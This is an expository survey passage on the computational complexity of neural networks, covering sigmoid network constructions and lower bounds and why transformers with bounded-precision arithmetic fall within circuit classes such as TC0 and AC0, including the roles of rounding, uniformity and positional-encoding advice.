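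The saving in wires is larger. Like the ReLU network for parity, a robust network of depth 3 can add up the inputs once and share the result, so about 3n wires are enough for any function of the number of ones, s. The first neuron outputs σ(s/n), whose values for consecutive s differ by at least 1/(6n). Each of n further neurons takes only this number as input and, with a weight of order n log n, tests whether s is at least k. The output neuron combines the results as in the threshold circuit for parity. The saving over constant-depth threshold circuits, where the number of wires for parity must grow faster than n, doesn't rely on unlimited precision, since the network has polynomial weights and constant separation. The saving almost disappears at depth 2, where robust networks need at least about n²/log² n wires for parity and n² are enough.

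### Inner product with few neurons

With unrestricted weights, sigmoid networks can also compute some functions with fewer neurons than threshold circuits or ReLU networks. The inner product modulo 2 of two n-bit strings x and y is the parity of the number of positions where both have a 1. Threshold circuits need at least on the order of n gates to compute it, and ReLU networks need at least about n/log n. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* gives a sigmoid network that computes it with O(√(n log n)) neurons.

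The construction replaces many small multiplications with one large one. Let x = 1101 and y = 1110. Read x backwards and y forwards as decimal numbers, and multiply them:

1011 × 1110 = 1,122,210

The thousands digit is 2, which is the number of positions where both strings have a 1. A 1 in position i of x and a 1 in position j of y together add a power of ten to the product, and this power is 1000 exactly when i = j. The network uses a power of two larger than n as its base instead of ten, so no digit overflows.

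Four sigmoids can multiply two numbers approximately. For a small h and any t where the sigmoid's second derivative σ″(t) isn't zero,

σ(t + hX + hY) − σ(t + hX) − σ(t + hY) + σ(t) ≈ σ″(t)h²XY

The terms without XY cancel, and the relative error shrinks with h. ReLU and threshold gates have no curvature, so this doesn't work for them.

The network splits the strings into k blocks, multiplies within each block using 4k neurons, and adds the products. The middle digit of the sum is the number of matching ones, and the last bit of that digit is the answer. A chain of about (n/k) log n further neurons extracts the bits of the sum one by one, from the largest down to the answer bit. With k close to √(n log n), the two parts of the network have similar sizes. Two strings of a million bits each require about 22,000 neurons.

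These savings require large numbers, which have thousands of binary digits in this example, and the four-sigmoid formula needs an even smaller h. The depth also grows with n, since each neuron in the chain depends on the previous ones. A variant of the construction lets the depth grow as slowly as desired while the number of neurons still grows more slowly than n, but the result doesn't extend to constant depth.

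### Lower bounds for robust networks

Robust networks match majority circuits only up to a polynomial factor, so superpolynomial lower bounds transfer automatically from circuits to networks, but bounds such as n^1.5 do not. For example, depth-2 majority circuits of polynomial size cannot compute the inner product modulo 2, so neither can depth-2 robust networks of polynomial size.

The 2026 paper proves that robust networks of depth 3 need at least n^1.5 neurons and n^2.5 wires, up to logarithmic factors, for a certain function that an algorithm can compute in polynomial time. Kane and Williams had proved the same bounds for depth-3 threshold circuits with a majority gate at the output. Their proof fixes most of the inputs at random, as does the proof that parity is outside AC0. In their circuits, fixing these inputs makes most threshold gates in the first layer constant.

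A sigmoid neuron does not become constant, and treating it as constant would leave an error that later layers could magnify. But its weighted sum usually either stays in a narrow range or lies far out where the sigmoid is almost flat, so a low-degree polynomial can approximate the neuron with an error below 1/n^c for any chosen c. A second-layer neuron only adds up its inputs, so the polynomials it receives combine into one. The remaining networks are few enough that a counting argument shows they cannot compute the function.

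Another new bound covers networks that can be wrong on some inputs. A robust network of constant depth d with fewer than n^(1/(2(d−1)) − c) neurons, for some constant c > 0, agrees with parity on barely more than half of all inputs.

These results are all far from showing that a problem lies outside TC0. Even for majority circuits of depth 3, the best known lower bound on the number of gates for an explicit function is n^1.5. For unrestricted sigmoid networks, a superpolynomial bound at depth 2 would imply one for depth-2 threshold circuits, and proving such a bound is a major open problem.

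### Activation functions that break the bounds

An activation function can contain the answers to a problem. Take any language L, and encode a bit string as an integer by putting a 1 in front of it and reading the result in binary. The string 0110 becomes 10110, which is 22. A neuron can compute this code for four-bit strings as

16 + 8x₁ + 4x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

We encode each binary string as an integer by putting a 1 in front and reading the result in binary, so 110 becomes 1110, or 14. The leading 1 gives strings of different lengths different codes. Let a(z) be 1 if z is the code of a string in L and 0 at all other integers, with straight lines in between. One neuron with activation function a decides L, even if L is undecidable or outside P/poly. The function is continuous, stays between 0 and 1, and has slope at most 1. Its values for strings in L and strings outside L differ by 1, the most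 that this range allows. Maass's theorem does not apply because a, though piecewise linear, has infinitely many pieces.

The construction needs weights of about 2ⁿ. If the weights are polynomial, a neuron can reach only polynomially many of the stored answers, and a non-uniform circuit can store those. The staircase argument then works for the activation function a, with steps that go down as well as up. More generally, networks with constant depth, polynomial size, polynomial weights and noticeable separation stay in non-uniform TC0 for any Lipschitz continuous activation function.

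The sine is a less artificial example. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. A single neuron that accepts a real number x when sin(wx) > 0 has infinite VC dimension, although it has only one weight. For example, the weight w = 2π × 5/16 labels the inputs 1, 2 and 4 as accept, reject and accept. In binary, 5/16 is 0.0101, where the first three digits after the point encode the labels, with 0 for accept and 1 for reject, and are followed by a final 1.

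| Input x | wx/2π in binary | sin(wx) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0101 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.101 | −0.71 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1 |

Each doubling of x moves the next digit of the fraction to the front. The sine is positive if that digit is 0 and negative if it is 1. The same method produces any labelling of 1, 2, 4, …, 2^m for any m.

Two sine neurons in sequence can compute any Boolean function of an n-bit string. The first outputs r = sin(ck), where k is a number encoding the string. For almost every c, the 2ⁿ possible values of r are linearly independent over the rationals. By a theorem of Kronecker, some weight W then brings every angle Wr as close as desired to 90° or −90° (modulo 360°), in whatever pattern the function requires. The second neuron's output, sin(Wr), is therefore close to 1 on accepted strings and close to −1 on rejected ones. Sine neurons keep this power even when the outputs for accepted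 and rejected strings must be well separated. Only a limit on the weights removes it, because choosing among 2^(2ⁿ) functions requires weights that carry 2ⁿ bits of information.

One might hope that the sigmoid's smooth, increasing shape rules this out, but Sontag showed that it does not. The following function rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

g(x) = ½ + arctan(x)/π + cos(x)/(2π(1 + x²))

The arctangent terms cancel in g(x) + g(−x), which leaves

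g(x) + g(−x) = 1 + cos(x)/(π(1 + x²))

Two neurons with opposite weights and biases can test the sign of a cosine. For instance, g(x) + g(−x) is about 0.97 at x = π, where the cosine is negative, and 1.008 at x = 2π, where it is positive. A shift of 90° turns the cosine into a sine, so these neurons again have infinite VC dimension.

This gap shrinks as x grows, which is why g gives robust networks no extra power. The function g meets all the conditions of the theorem by Maass, Schnitger and Sontag, so robust networks with activation g compute exactly the functions in TC0. In Sontag's example, two neurons can compute any Boolean function, and Maass draws the same conclusion from it, that the theorem needs its assumptions on weights and separation.

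### Conditions that restore a bound

Three properties of the activation function lead to an upper bound for networks of constant depth and polynomial size.

| Property | Restriction on the network | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomially many polynomial pieces of bounded degree | none | non-uniform TC0 |
| Threshold circuits can compute its digits | polynomially many bits per weight, separation at least 2^(−n^k) | non-uniform TC0 |
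| Definable from the exponential in a suitable way | none | polynomial VC dimension |

The second property means that a constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuit can take a number z with polynomially many bits and compute polynomially many digits of the activation function at z. The sigmoid has this property, and Maass and colleagues note that threshold circuits can therefore simulate sigmoid networks, even with weights as large as 2^(n^k), with a constant-factor increase in depth. The sine also has it, since a circuit can subtract multiples of 2π and then use a power series. The function a generally lacks it, because its value at a code with n + 1 bits is the answer to a question about L.

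In *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, Karpinski and Macintyre (1996) proved that a sigmoid network with arbitrary real weights, m neurons and l adjustable parameters has VC dimension O((lm)²). They also proved polynomial bounds for networks with Pfaffian activation functions, which satisfy a chain of polynomial differential equations. The sigmoid σ is Pfaffian because its derivative is σ(1 − σ).

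A bound on VC dimension limits how many functions a network can compute, but it does not place them in a circuit class. If the VC dimension is D, a network with a fixed architecture can compute at most about 2^(nD) of the 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions on n bits as its weights vary. Polynomial-size sigmoid networks therefore cannot compute most Boolean functions, but this counting argument does not identify a specific function that they cannot compute.

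Koiran used the same result to derive a lower bound on network size for the selection problem, in which a network must output one of n data bits, given its address. Fixing the data bits changes only the biases of the neurons and leaves a network whose only input is the address. As the data bits vary, this network computes every function of the n addresses, so its VC dimension is at least n. With m neurons and at most m adjustable biases, the VC dimension is O(m⁴), so m must be at least proportional to n^(1/4).

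At depth 2, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* improves this to n/log n with a better estimate of the VC dimension. For unrestricted networks of larger constant depth, the paper does not improve the previous best bound, n^(1/4). For a million data bits, ignoring constant factors, that bound requires at least 32 neurons, while the best known construction uses about 1,000.

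## Why transformers with rounded numbers lie in TC0

Maass's theorem does not cover softmax attention, because the exponential function, like the sigmoid, is not piecewise polynomial. Rounding avoids this problem because, when a transformer stores its numbers in a limited number of bits, each operation maps bits to bits. The remaining question is how large and how deep a threshold circuit must be to compute each operation.

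### The theorem

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision recognises only languages in uniform TC0. More exactly, let c and d be constants, and suppose that a transformer with d layers stores the vector at each position in at most c log₂ n bits when it reads n tokens. Then a uniform family of threshold circuits of polynomial size computes the same output in depth

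3 + (9 + 2δ)d

where δ is the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers. As δ is also a constant, the whole depth is constant.

The theorem covers softmax attention and any other rule that computes a weight from each pair of vectors and divides it by the sum of the weights. With c log₂ n bits, a transformer can store a position between 1 and n or a fraction such as s/n, but it cannot copy the whole input into one vector.

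### Small tables and long sums

Most steps of the proof need no threshold gates. A function of c log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can contain its complete table. The circuit has NOT gates for the input bits, one AND gate for each possible input, and one OR gate for each output bit. This takes depth 3 and about n^c gates for any such function, so the same bounds apply to an exponential or a square root as to an addition.

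A table for a sum over all n positions would be too large, because the sum depends on about n log n bits and the table would have more than n^n rows if c is above 1. Summing is the only step that needs threshold gates, and it relies on the theorem that iterated addition, the sum of n numbers with n bits each, is in uniform TC0.

A circuit can do this by splitting each number into blocks of b bits, where b is log₂ n rounded up. The n blocks in the same place add up to less than n · 2^b, so their sum fits into 2b bits. This sum weights the input bits by 1, 2, 4 and so on, and it has only polynomially many possible values. The design of the four-bit parity circuit therefore works here too, with one threshold gate for each possible value above 0 and one output gate for each binary digit of the sum.

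Each block sum overlaps only with the next block, so the sums of the even-numbered blocks fit side by side in one long number, and the sums of the odd-numbered blocks fit in another. An ordinary adder then adds the two numbers. For example, splitting 4821 + 9977 + 6563 into blocks of two decimal digits gives the block sums 48 + 99 + 65 = 212 and 21 + 77 + 63 = 161, and the total is 21,200 + 161 = 21,361.

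### One layer at a time

The circuit first turns the token at each position i into a vector xᵢ. The circuit contains the binary digits of every i as constants, so a depth-3 lookup table can compute xᵢ from the token and its position.

In each layer, the circuit then works through attention as follows.

1. For each of the n² pairs of positions, a table takes xᵢ and xⱼ and returns exp(sᵢⱼ). It covers the query, the key, their product and the exponential at once. This takes depth 3.
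2. For each i, iterated addition computes the total Zᵢ of these exponentials in depth δ.
3. A table takes exp(sᵢⱼ), Zᵢ and xⱼ and returns the weighted value αᵢⱼvⱼ, which includes the division. This takes depth 3.
4. Iterated addition sums the weighted values over all j in depth δ.
5. A last table takes the results of all heads together with xᵢ. It adds them, applies layer normalisation and the feedforward network, and returns the new vector in depth 3.

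Each layer therefore has depth 9 + 2δ. The new vectors again have at most c log₂ n bits, so the next layer can use tables of the same size. Repeating this d times gives the depth in the theorem, and the circuit size stays polynomial.

The tables in this proof are unrealistically large for vectors with many coordinates. A vector of a thousand 16-bit coordinates has 16,000 bits, so its table would have 2^16,000 rows. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, instead build a circuit for each arithmetic operation. Their proof also gives a stricter form of uniformity, DLOGTIME-uniformity, and allows causal masking, under which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states the bound for vectors whose length is polynomial in n and credits it to Merrill and Sabharwal.

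| Step | Short vectors, O(log n) bits | Long vectors or numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | table | stored constants, addition |
| Attention scores | table | multiplication, iterated addition |
| Exponential | table | power series |
| Sum over positions | iterated addition | iterated addition |
| Division | table | iterated multiplication |
| Layer normalisation | table | iterated addition, square root, division |
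| Feedforward network | table | multiplication, iterated addition, comparison with 0 |

### Products, quotients and power series

The last column depends mainly on a theorem by Hesse, Allender and Barrington, which places iterated multiplication, the product of n numbers with n bits each, in uniform TC0. Their circuits compute the remainders of each number modulo many small primes. Multiplying remainders is easy because it reduces to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers 3¹ to 3⁶ are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every nonzero remainder is a power of 3. To multiply 2, 6 and 5, a circuit adds their exponents, 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, and looks up 3¹⁰, which equals 3⁴ modulo 7, or 4. The full product is 60, which also leaves the remainder 4. Recovering the full product from its remainders with uniform circuits is the hard part.

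Division follows from iterated multiplication. After scaling by a power of 2, the divisor y lies between ½ and 1. With u = 1 − y,

1/y = 1 + u + u² + u³ + …

Each power of u is an iterated product, and stopping after the first k terms leaves an error of at most 2^(1−k). Division is also among the hardest problems that log-precision transformers could solve. Merrill and Sabharwal show that any such transformer's answer is one binary digit of a quotient a/b, where first-order formulas define the integers a and b from the input.

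The exponential can also be computed from a power series. A circuit finds a whole number k and a remainder r between 0 and ln 2 such that x = k ln 2 + r, so eˣ = 2ᵏ · eʳ. Summing a number of terms proportional to p gives eʳ to p binary digits, and the factor 2ᵏ only changes the exponent of a floating-point number. Threshold circuits for analytic functions go back to Reif and Tate. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) derives the uniform version from the work of Hesse, Allender and Barrington. The square root in layer normalisation can be computed similarly, and squaring a candidate result shows which way to round it.

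### The bits for 1,024 tokens

For n = 1,024, log₂ n is 10. If c = 2 and the vectors have a single coordinate, every number has 20 bits. If these are fixed-point numbers, whose binary point is always in the same place, the sum of 1,024 of them needs at most 10 more bits, or 30 in total.

Adding floating-point numbers exactly takes far more digits. Merrill and Sabharwal use half of the bits for a signed whole number m and half for a signed exponent e, which together represent m · 2^e. With 10 bits each, m and e range from −511 to 511. The circuit first multiplies all the numbers by 2⁵¹¹, which makes them whole numbers of up to 1,031 binary digits plus a sign. Their sum has up to 1,041 digits. The circuit then keeps only the first nine digits and a new exponent, which changes the sum by less than 0.4%. In general, if each number is stored in p bits, the expanded numbers have about 2^(p/2) digits.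 This is polynomial in n when p is proportional to log n, but exponential when p is proportional to n.

With blocks of 10 bits, a block sum is at most 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552, just below 2²⁰. Computing one block sum therefore takes about a million threshold gates, and computing all 104 takes about 110 million. A head also has 1,048,576 pairs of positions, and the table for each pair has 2⁴⁰ rows. The tables therefore take about 10¹⁸ gates, so the proof is not a practical way to build the circuit.

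### From hard attention to softmax

Research on these bounds began with transformers whose attention selects a single position. Hahn showed limits on them in 2020, and Hao, Angluin and Frank showed in 2022 that they lie in AC0, even when they compute with arbitrary rational numbers.

The precision doesn't matter in this case because each vector has few possible values. With two kinds of token and 1,024 positions, the initial vectors have 2,048 = 2¹¹ possible values. After one layer with one head, a vector depends only on its own earlier value and that of the selected position, so it has at most 2²² possible values, and after two layers at most 2⁴⁴. A circuit can refer to each value by a number of 22 or 44 bits, regardless of how many digits the value has. The circuit then uses tables to compare the scores, and an AND gate for each position to check that no other position has a higher score.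 It never has to add up a long list, so it needs no threshold gates.

This argument fails for attention that averages, because an average can depend on all n positions. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) showed that transformers with average hard attention and O(log n)-bit floating-point numbers are in non-uniform TC0. Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved the same bound for softmax attention, also with O(log n) bits. Strobl made the bound for average hard attention uniform, and Merrill and Sabharwal did the same for softmax. All four results assume O(log n) bits of precision, which left open whether transformers with longer numbers could compute functions outside TC0.

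### Exact averages and polynomially many bits

Chiang closed much of this gap. The first result covers transformers with average hard attention, rational weights and no layer normalisation, and it requires no rounding. A circuit can store every value as a fraction of two integers. Adding n fractions with different denominators can multiply their length by n, so after L layers the fractions have on the order of p · n^L bits, where p is the number of bits in the position vectors. For p = 20, n = 1,024 and two layers, this is about 21 million bits. The length is still polynomial in n, so threshold circuits can do the arithmetic exactly. Maass's theorem already put similar transformers with arbitrary real weights in non-uniform TC0, and Chiang's restriction to rational weights makes the bound uniform.

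Chiang's second result covers softmax transformers with polynomially many bits per number. The exponential of a number can then be so large or so small that its full expansion has exponentially many digits, so the circuit can no longer convert floating-point numbers into integers before adding them. Instead, it sorts the numbers into groups with similar exponents and adds up each group exactly. The groups are so far apart that the largest group sum almost always determines the rounded total.

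The exception is a tie. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and the largest group adds up to 124,500, exactly halfway between 124,000 and 125,000. The total rounds up if the remaining numbers add up to 10⁻⁵⁰ and down if they add up to −10⁻⁵⁰. Only the sign of the remaining sum matters, and the second-largest group sum determines it.

Chiang also proved a result that does not depend on how numbers are rounded. Small errors in the inputs to softmax change its outputs by at most a constant multiple of the error, and summing n terms magnifies errors by at most a factor of n. A TC0 circuit can therefore approximate the output of an exact softmax transformer to within 2^(−n^k) for any fixed k. If the exact output is always further than this from the threshold between acceptance and rejection, the circuit gives the same answers as the transformer. The same separation condition places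 sigmoid networks with long weights in TC0.

### Why constant precision gives AC0

If the number of bits is fixed for all n, a transformer can lose the ability to count. The 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, keeps eight significant binary digits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and a running total of ones never gets past that value.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with constant precision recognises only languages in AC0 if it rounds after every addition. The running total has only finitely many possible values, and each new number moves it from one value to another, so the sum behaves like a finite automaton. In general, such automata can do more than AC0 circuits. For example, a two-state automaton can compute parity, which AC0 circuits cannot,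 by switching its state whenever it reads a one.

Rounded addition cannot switch back and forth like this because it preserves order. If x ≥ x′, then x + y is at least x′ + y after rounding. So if adding a fixed list of numbers raises the total from x, adding the list again cannot lower it, and the total never returns to x however many times the list is repeated. Likewise, if the list lowers the total the first time, repeating it cannot raise the total. By a theorem of McNaughton and Papert, automata without such cycles recognise only languages in AC0. The depth of the resulting circuit depends on the number of states, so this proof does not extend to precision that grows with n.

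Researchers disagree about whether constant precision is the better model. Li and colleagues point out that real transformers use 16 or 32 bits at every length. Merrill and Sabharwal had argued earlier that fixed precision rules out attention patterns that real transformers use. Spreading attention evenly over n positions requires the weight 1/n, which rounds to zero once n is large enough. By their estimates, this happens beyond 2¹³⁴ tokens in bfloat16, 2²⁶ (67 million) in ordinary 16-bit floating point, and 2,048 in an 8-bit format. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, which is comparable to 16 or 32 bits, so log precision seems the more useful model at these lengths. The exception is a machine that also keeps its running totals in a short format. In bfloat16, adding 1,024 weights of 1/1,024 one by one gives ¼ instead of 1.

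### When and in what order a machine rounds

Constant precision puts a transformer in AC0 only if it also rounds the intermediate sums. In *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023) assume instead that the transformer computes each average exactly and then rounds it. Suppose numbers have two binary digits after the point and are rounded down. An average of 512/1,024 then remains 0.5, while 511/1,024 becomes 0.25. The transformer can therefore compute majority, which is not in AC0.

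Chiang and colleagues prove that every language recognised under this rule is definable in a first-order logic that can count positions and compare the counts. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite the paper as one source for the AC0 bound, but the paper's theorem gives this larger class. The logic is still weaker than uniform TC0. It can identify a position only by its remainder after division by fixed numbers, because rational sinusoidal position vectors repeat. For a suitable M, it therefore cannot distinguish M zeros followed by M ones from the same string with its first zero and first one swapped.

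For log precision, the proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Chiang also assume exact sums with one rounding at the end. Li and colleagues object that real machines round after each addition, and they prove that the TC0 bound still holds with this kind of rounding for fixed-point numbers. Adding two fixed-point numbers causes an error only if the result is out of range. With floating-point numbers, the digits lost in an addition depend on the size of the running total, and Li and colleagues left this case open. Their AC0 theorem also assumes that the machine adds from left to right. They left for later work the case where the machine adds in a tree, as parallel hardware often does.

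The order of addition matters because rounded addition is not associative. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, but (1 + 1) + 256 is 258. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines a reduction order as a list of which two entries to add at each step, so four numbers have 18 reduction orders.

Rounding can give a transformer abilities that it lacks in exact arithmetic. Without position vectors or masking, an exact transformer cannot use the order of its tokens, because reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs in the same way. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that a floating-point transformer can detect the order of distinct tokens from the third one on, because the rounding errors of a left-to-right sum depend on the order of its terms. It cannot tell which of the first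 two tokens came first, since a + b and b + a round to the same number. Rounding also prevents the transformer from computing some functions that do not depend on order when inputs are long, because repeatedly adding the same number eventually stops changing the total.

If the order of additions varies from run to run, the transformer no longer computes a single function of its input, and it is unclear what it would mean for a circuit class to contain it. *CertiSum* (2026) notes that this happens on real hardware when parallel processes add to a shared total as they finish. Exact accumulation prevents this by adding in a register wide enough to avoid intermediate rounding and then rounding once, so the result is the same for every order. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume this rule, so their model describes a machine that is possible but not typical.

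### How the bound changes with precision

| Bits per number | Attention | Rounding | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | softmax | after every addition | AC0 |
| Constant | softmax | after each exact average | counting logic within uniform TC0 |
| O(log n) | softmax or average hard | after each exact sum | uniform TC0 |
| Polynomial in n | softmax | after each exact sum | uniform TC0 |
| Unlimited | single position | none | AC0 |
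| Unlimited, rational weights | average hard, no layer normalisation | none | uniform TC0 |
| Unlimited | softmax | none | uniform TC0 if the margin is at least 2^(−n^k) |

Ordinary transformers may fall short of these bounds, partly because a head compares only n² pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit can have n³ gates or more. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by appending polynomially many blank tokens to the input, which gives the transformer more positions. For uniform families of such transformers, the bounds become exact. Constant precision gives uniform AC0, and precision that grows at least like log n gives uniform TC0. Polynomially many bits are no more powerful than O(log n) bits, and softmax and average hard attention are equally powerful.

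The equalities require each vector to have at least on the order of log n bits in total, since fewer bits could not identify its position. For 1,024 positions, ten one-bit coordinates are enough, and so is one ten-bit coordinate. But as n grows, adding coordinates of constant precision leaves the transformer in AC0, while adding bits to each coordinate lets it count.

### What one more bit buys

Circuit classes are too coarse to show the effect of a single bit, because 7-bit and 8-bit numbers both count as constant precision. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) measure this effect for transformers with one layer of softmax attention that decide whether two bit strings are equal. For every p, and for a suitable encoding of the input, such a transformer can compare strings of 2p − 1 bits using p-bit fixed-point numbers, but no choice of weights works with p − 1 bits.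 For example, it needs 8-bit numbers to compare strings of 15 bits.

Their construction compares the first halves of the strings in the numerator of the softmax average and the second halves in the denominator. The impossibility proof uses communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people must exchange to solve a problem together. If each person holds one string, they must in the worst case exchange about as many bits as a string contains to be sure whether the strings are equal. If a transformer could compare the strings with too few bits, the two people could exchange only their shares of the attention sums, which would take fewer bits than this minimum.

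Chakrabarti and colleagues prove an almost equally sharp result for softmax attention with floating-point numbers. They suggest that their theorem helps explain why language models lose accuracy when engineers store their numbers in fewer bits. In one experiment they cite, 8-bit activations reduced the average score of the language model BERT-base on a set of language tasks from 84.06% to 79.61%. The theorem is weak evidence for this explanation, because BERT-base has twelve layers and because a model can also lose accuracy when rounding changes weights that were tuned at higher precision, even if other weights at the lower precision would work.

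## Uniformity, positional encodings and real constants

A non-uniform circuit family can decide an undecidable set of strings 1ⁿ (n ones in a row) by storing the answer for each n in Cₙ, the circuit for inputs of length n. For example, the stored bit could be 1 if the n-th Turing machine halts and 0 otherwise. A single AND gate that reads this bit and all the inputs then decides the set, so the set is in non-uniform AC0 and therefore in non-uniform TC0. No algorithm can generate these circuits, but a non-uniform class requires only that they exist.

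A theorem that places a network in non-uniform TC0 therefore doesn't imply that the network's languages are in P, or even that a program could decide them. Merrill and Sabharwal give this as their reason for wanting a uniform bound on transformers.

### Three kinds of uniformity

A uniformity condition excludes such families by requiring an algorithm that generates the circuits. The three common conditions differ in how much time or memory the algorithm may use.

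| Condition | What the algorithm must do | Consequence for a TC0 family |
|---|---|---|
| P-uniform | print Cₙ in time polynomial in n | the language is in P |
| L-uniform | print Cₙ using O(log n) bits of memory | the language is in L |
| DLOGTIME-uniform | answer any question about a single gate or wire in O(log n) time | a first-order formula with majority quantifiers defines the language |

L is the class of problems that a program can solve with O(log n) bits of working memory, which is enough for a fixed number of pointers into the input. Such a program cannot store the whole circuit, but it can recompute each gate's description when needed. Under the strictest condition, the algorithm has time for little more than reading the gate numbers. Chiang uses the logical description of the resulting circuit class, in which a majority quantifier means that a formula holds at more than half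 of the positions.

The conditions differ in which bits a circuit may store. A P-uniform circuit may store any bit that a program can compute from 1ⁿ in polynomial time. In an L-uniform circuit, the bit could record whether n is prime, since a machine with logarithmic memory can try every divisor. O(log n) time is too short for this method, so a DLOGTIME-uniform circuit would instead use its own gates to test all possible pairs of factors in parallel.

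In the 1980s Beame, Cook and Hoover designed fast parallel circuits for division, but the circuits contained a product of many primes that took polynomial time to compute. Chiu, Davida and Litow later showed that division circuits can be constructed using only logarithmic memory, and Hesse, Allender and Barrington reduced the requirement further to DLOGTIME.

Nobody has proved that the three uniform versions of TC0 differ. Proving that the L-uniform and P-uniform versions differ would also prove that L and P differ, because if L equals P, a machine with logarithmic memory can compute every symbol of a P-uniform circuit's description. The strictest condition, DLOGTIME uniformity, makes some impossibility proofs easier. Allender's 1999 proof that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 does not contain the permanent depends on uniformity.

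### Position vectors as advice

In complexity theory, advice is information that depends only on the length of the input. The stored bit above is one bit of advice. P/poly is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve if it also receives, for each input length n, an advice string of length polynomial in n, such as a description of Cₙ.

If a network uses the same weights at every input length n, and those weights have finitely many digits, they hold a fixed amount of information and cannot supply new advice for every n. Unlimited advice has to come from position vectors, weights with infinitely many digits, a network that changes with n, or an unusual activation function, such as the piecewise linear function that stored the answers to an undecidable problem.

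Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* how easily position vectors can do this. Let f be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each length, and give position i the vector (i, f(i)). An attention head with the constant query γ and the key j at position j has the score γj, so the last position scores highest and each step to the left divides the weight by e^γ. For γ = 2, the last position gets a weight of at least 1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.86 at every length. The head outputs the weighted average of f(1), …, f(n), which is at least 0.86 if f(n) = 1 and at most 0.14 if f(n) = 0. Comparing the output with ½ therefore gives f(n).

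Thus, for any language over a one-symbol alphabet, including the undecidable set of strings 1ⁿ above, there is a single transformer with one rule for position vectors that recognises it. If the transformer has no layer normalisation, it doesn't need the attention head, because the vector at the last position already contains f(n).

With two symbols, more advice is necessary. Suppose the answer depends only on the number of ones, s. Each length n then has n + 1 answers, which may change completely from one length to the next. Dooley and colleagues adapt Chiang and Cholak's parity transformer, which determines s and marks position s. Its position vectors contain alternating signs. Replacing these signs with the desired answers for s = 1, 2, …, n lets the same trained weights compute any such function, but the position vectors must now depend on n as well as the position.

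In the one-symbol case, the vector (i, f(i)) takes only about log₂ n + 1 bits, so log precision alone does not guarantee a uniform bound. Merrill and Sabharwal's uniform theorem, unlike their non-uniform one, also requires that a machine with O(log n) bits of memory can compute the position vectors and the functions inside each layer.

Both theorems use the same circuit, and the extra condition allows a machine to print it. The machine computes the entries of each lookup table row by row, which would be impossible if f were uncomputable. It also pads the subcircuits to equal sizes so that it can compute any gate's number from a few counters.

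Ehrmuth and Strieker place no restrictions on the position vectors of real-valued transformers, since constant gates can hold any real numbers. Their upper bound, FSAC0 with sign gates, is therefore non-uniform. They add that transformers cannot compute every function in this class because circuit families are non-uniform. This reason is not sufficient, since their definition also lets the position vectors contain uncomputable information. The argument holds for transformers whose position vectors and constants an algorithm can generate.

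### Advice as part of the input

A transformer can also receive advice as extra input. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers that reads the description of a threshold circuit of depth d, followed by a bit string x, and outputs the circuit's answer on x. The transformer's weights depend on d but not on n.

One layer fetches the values of a gate's inputs and the next averages them, as in Ehrmuth and Strieker's later construction for arithmetic circuits. The description represents the threshold by a block of ones and zeros as long as the list of inputs. For example, a gate with five inputs and threshold 2 has the block 11000. If three of its inputs are 1, one attention head averages the inputs to get 3/5 and another averages the block to get 2/5. The gate outputs 1 because 3/5 is at least 2/5.

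The transformer can recognise any language in non-uniform TC0, even an undecidable one, if it receives the description of Cₙ as advice with every input of length n. Merrill and Sabharwal call the class of problems that log-precision transformers can solve with such advice T/poly, by analogy with P/poly, and conclude that it contains all of non-uniform TC0. It contains nothing more, because the circuit that simulates the transformer can store the advice string as constants.

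The advice must be the same for all inputs of length n, since otherwise it could contain the answer. It must also come from outside the model. Without advice, log-precision transformers that meet the memory condition recognise only decidable languages.

### Uniform families of transformers

Some theorems need a network that grows with n. At constant precision, for example, the position vectors need more coordinates. Choosing the weights separately for each n would again allow arbitrary advice. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) therefore requires two Turing machines with logarithmic memory. One receives 1ⁿ and prints the weights of the transformer Tₙ, and the other receives 1ⁿ and a position i and prints the vector for that position.

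London and Kanade present this definition as a compromise between unrelated networks for each length and a single network for all lengths. They point out that Meta raised the context window from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens and doubled the width of its largest model between Llama 2 and Llama 3. This shows that developers build new models for longer inputs, but they get the weights by training on data, not from a small algorithm whose only input is n. The definition is better understood as a way to rule out hidden advice than as a description of how developers make models.

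In these families, the position vectors can describe an entire circuit. London and Kanade also pad the input with blank tokens, each standing for a gate or a wire of Cₙ. Each blank token's position vector specifies which gate the token belongs to and where it gets its value. A machine with logarithmic memory that can generate the circuits can therefore generate the position vectors too, while arbitrary circuits require arbitrary vectors. As a result, London and Kanade's theorem that constant-precision transformers with such padding are equivalent to AC0 has both a uniform and a non-uniform version.

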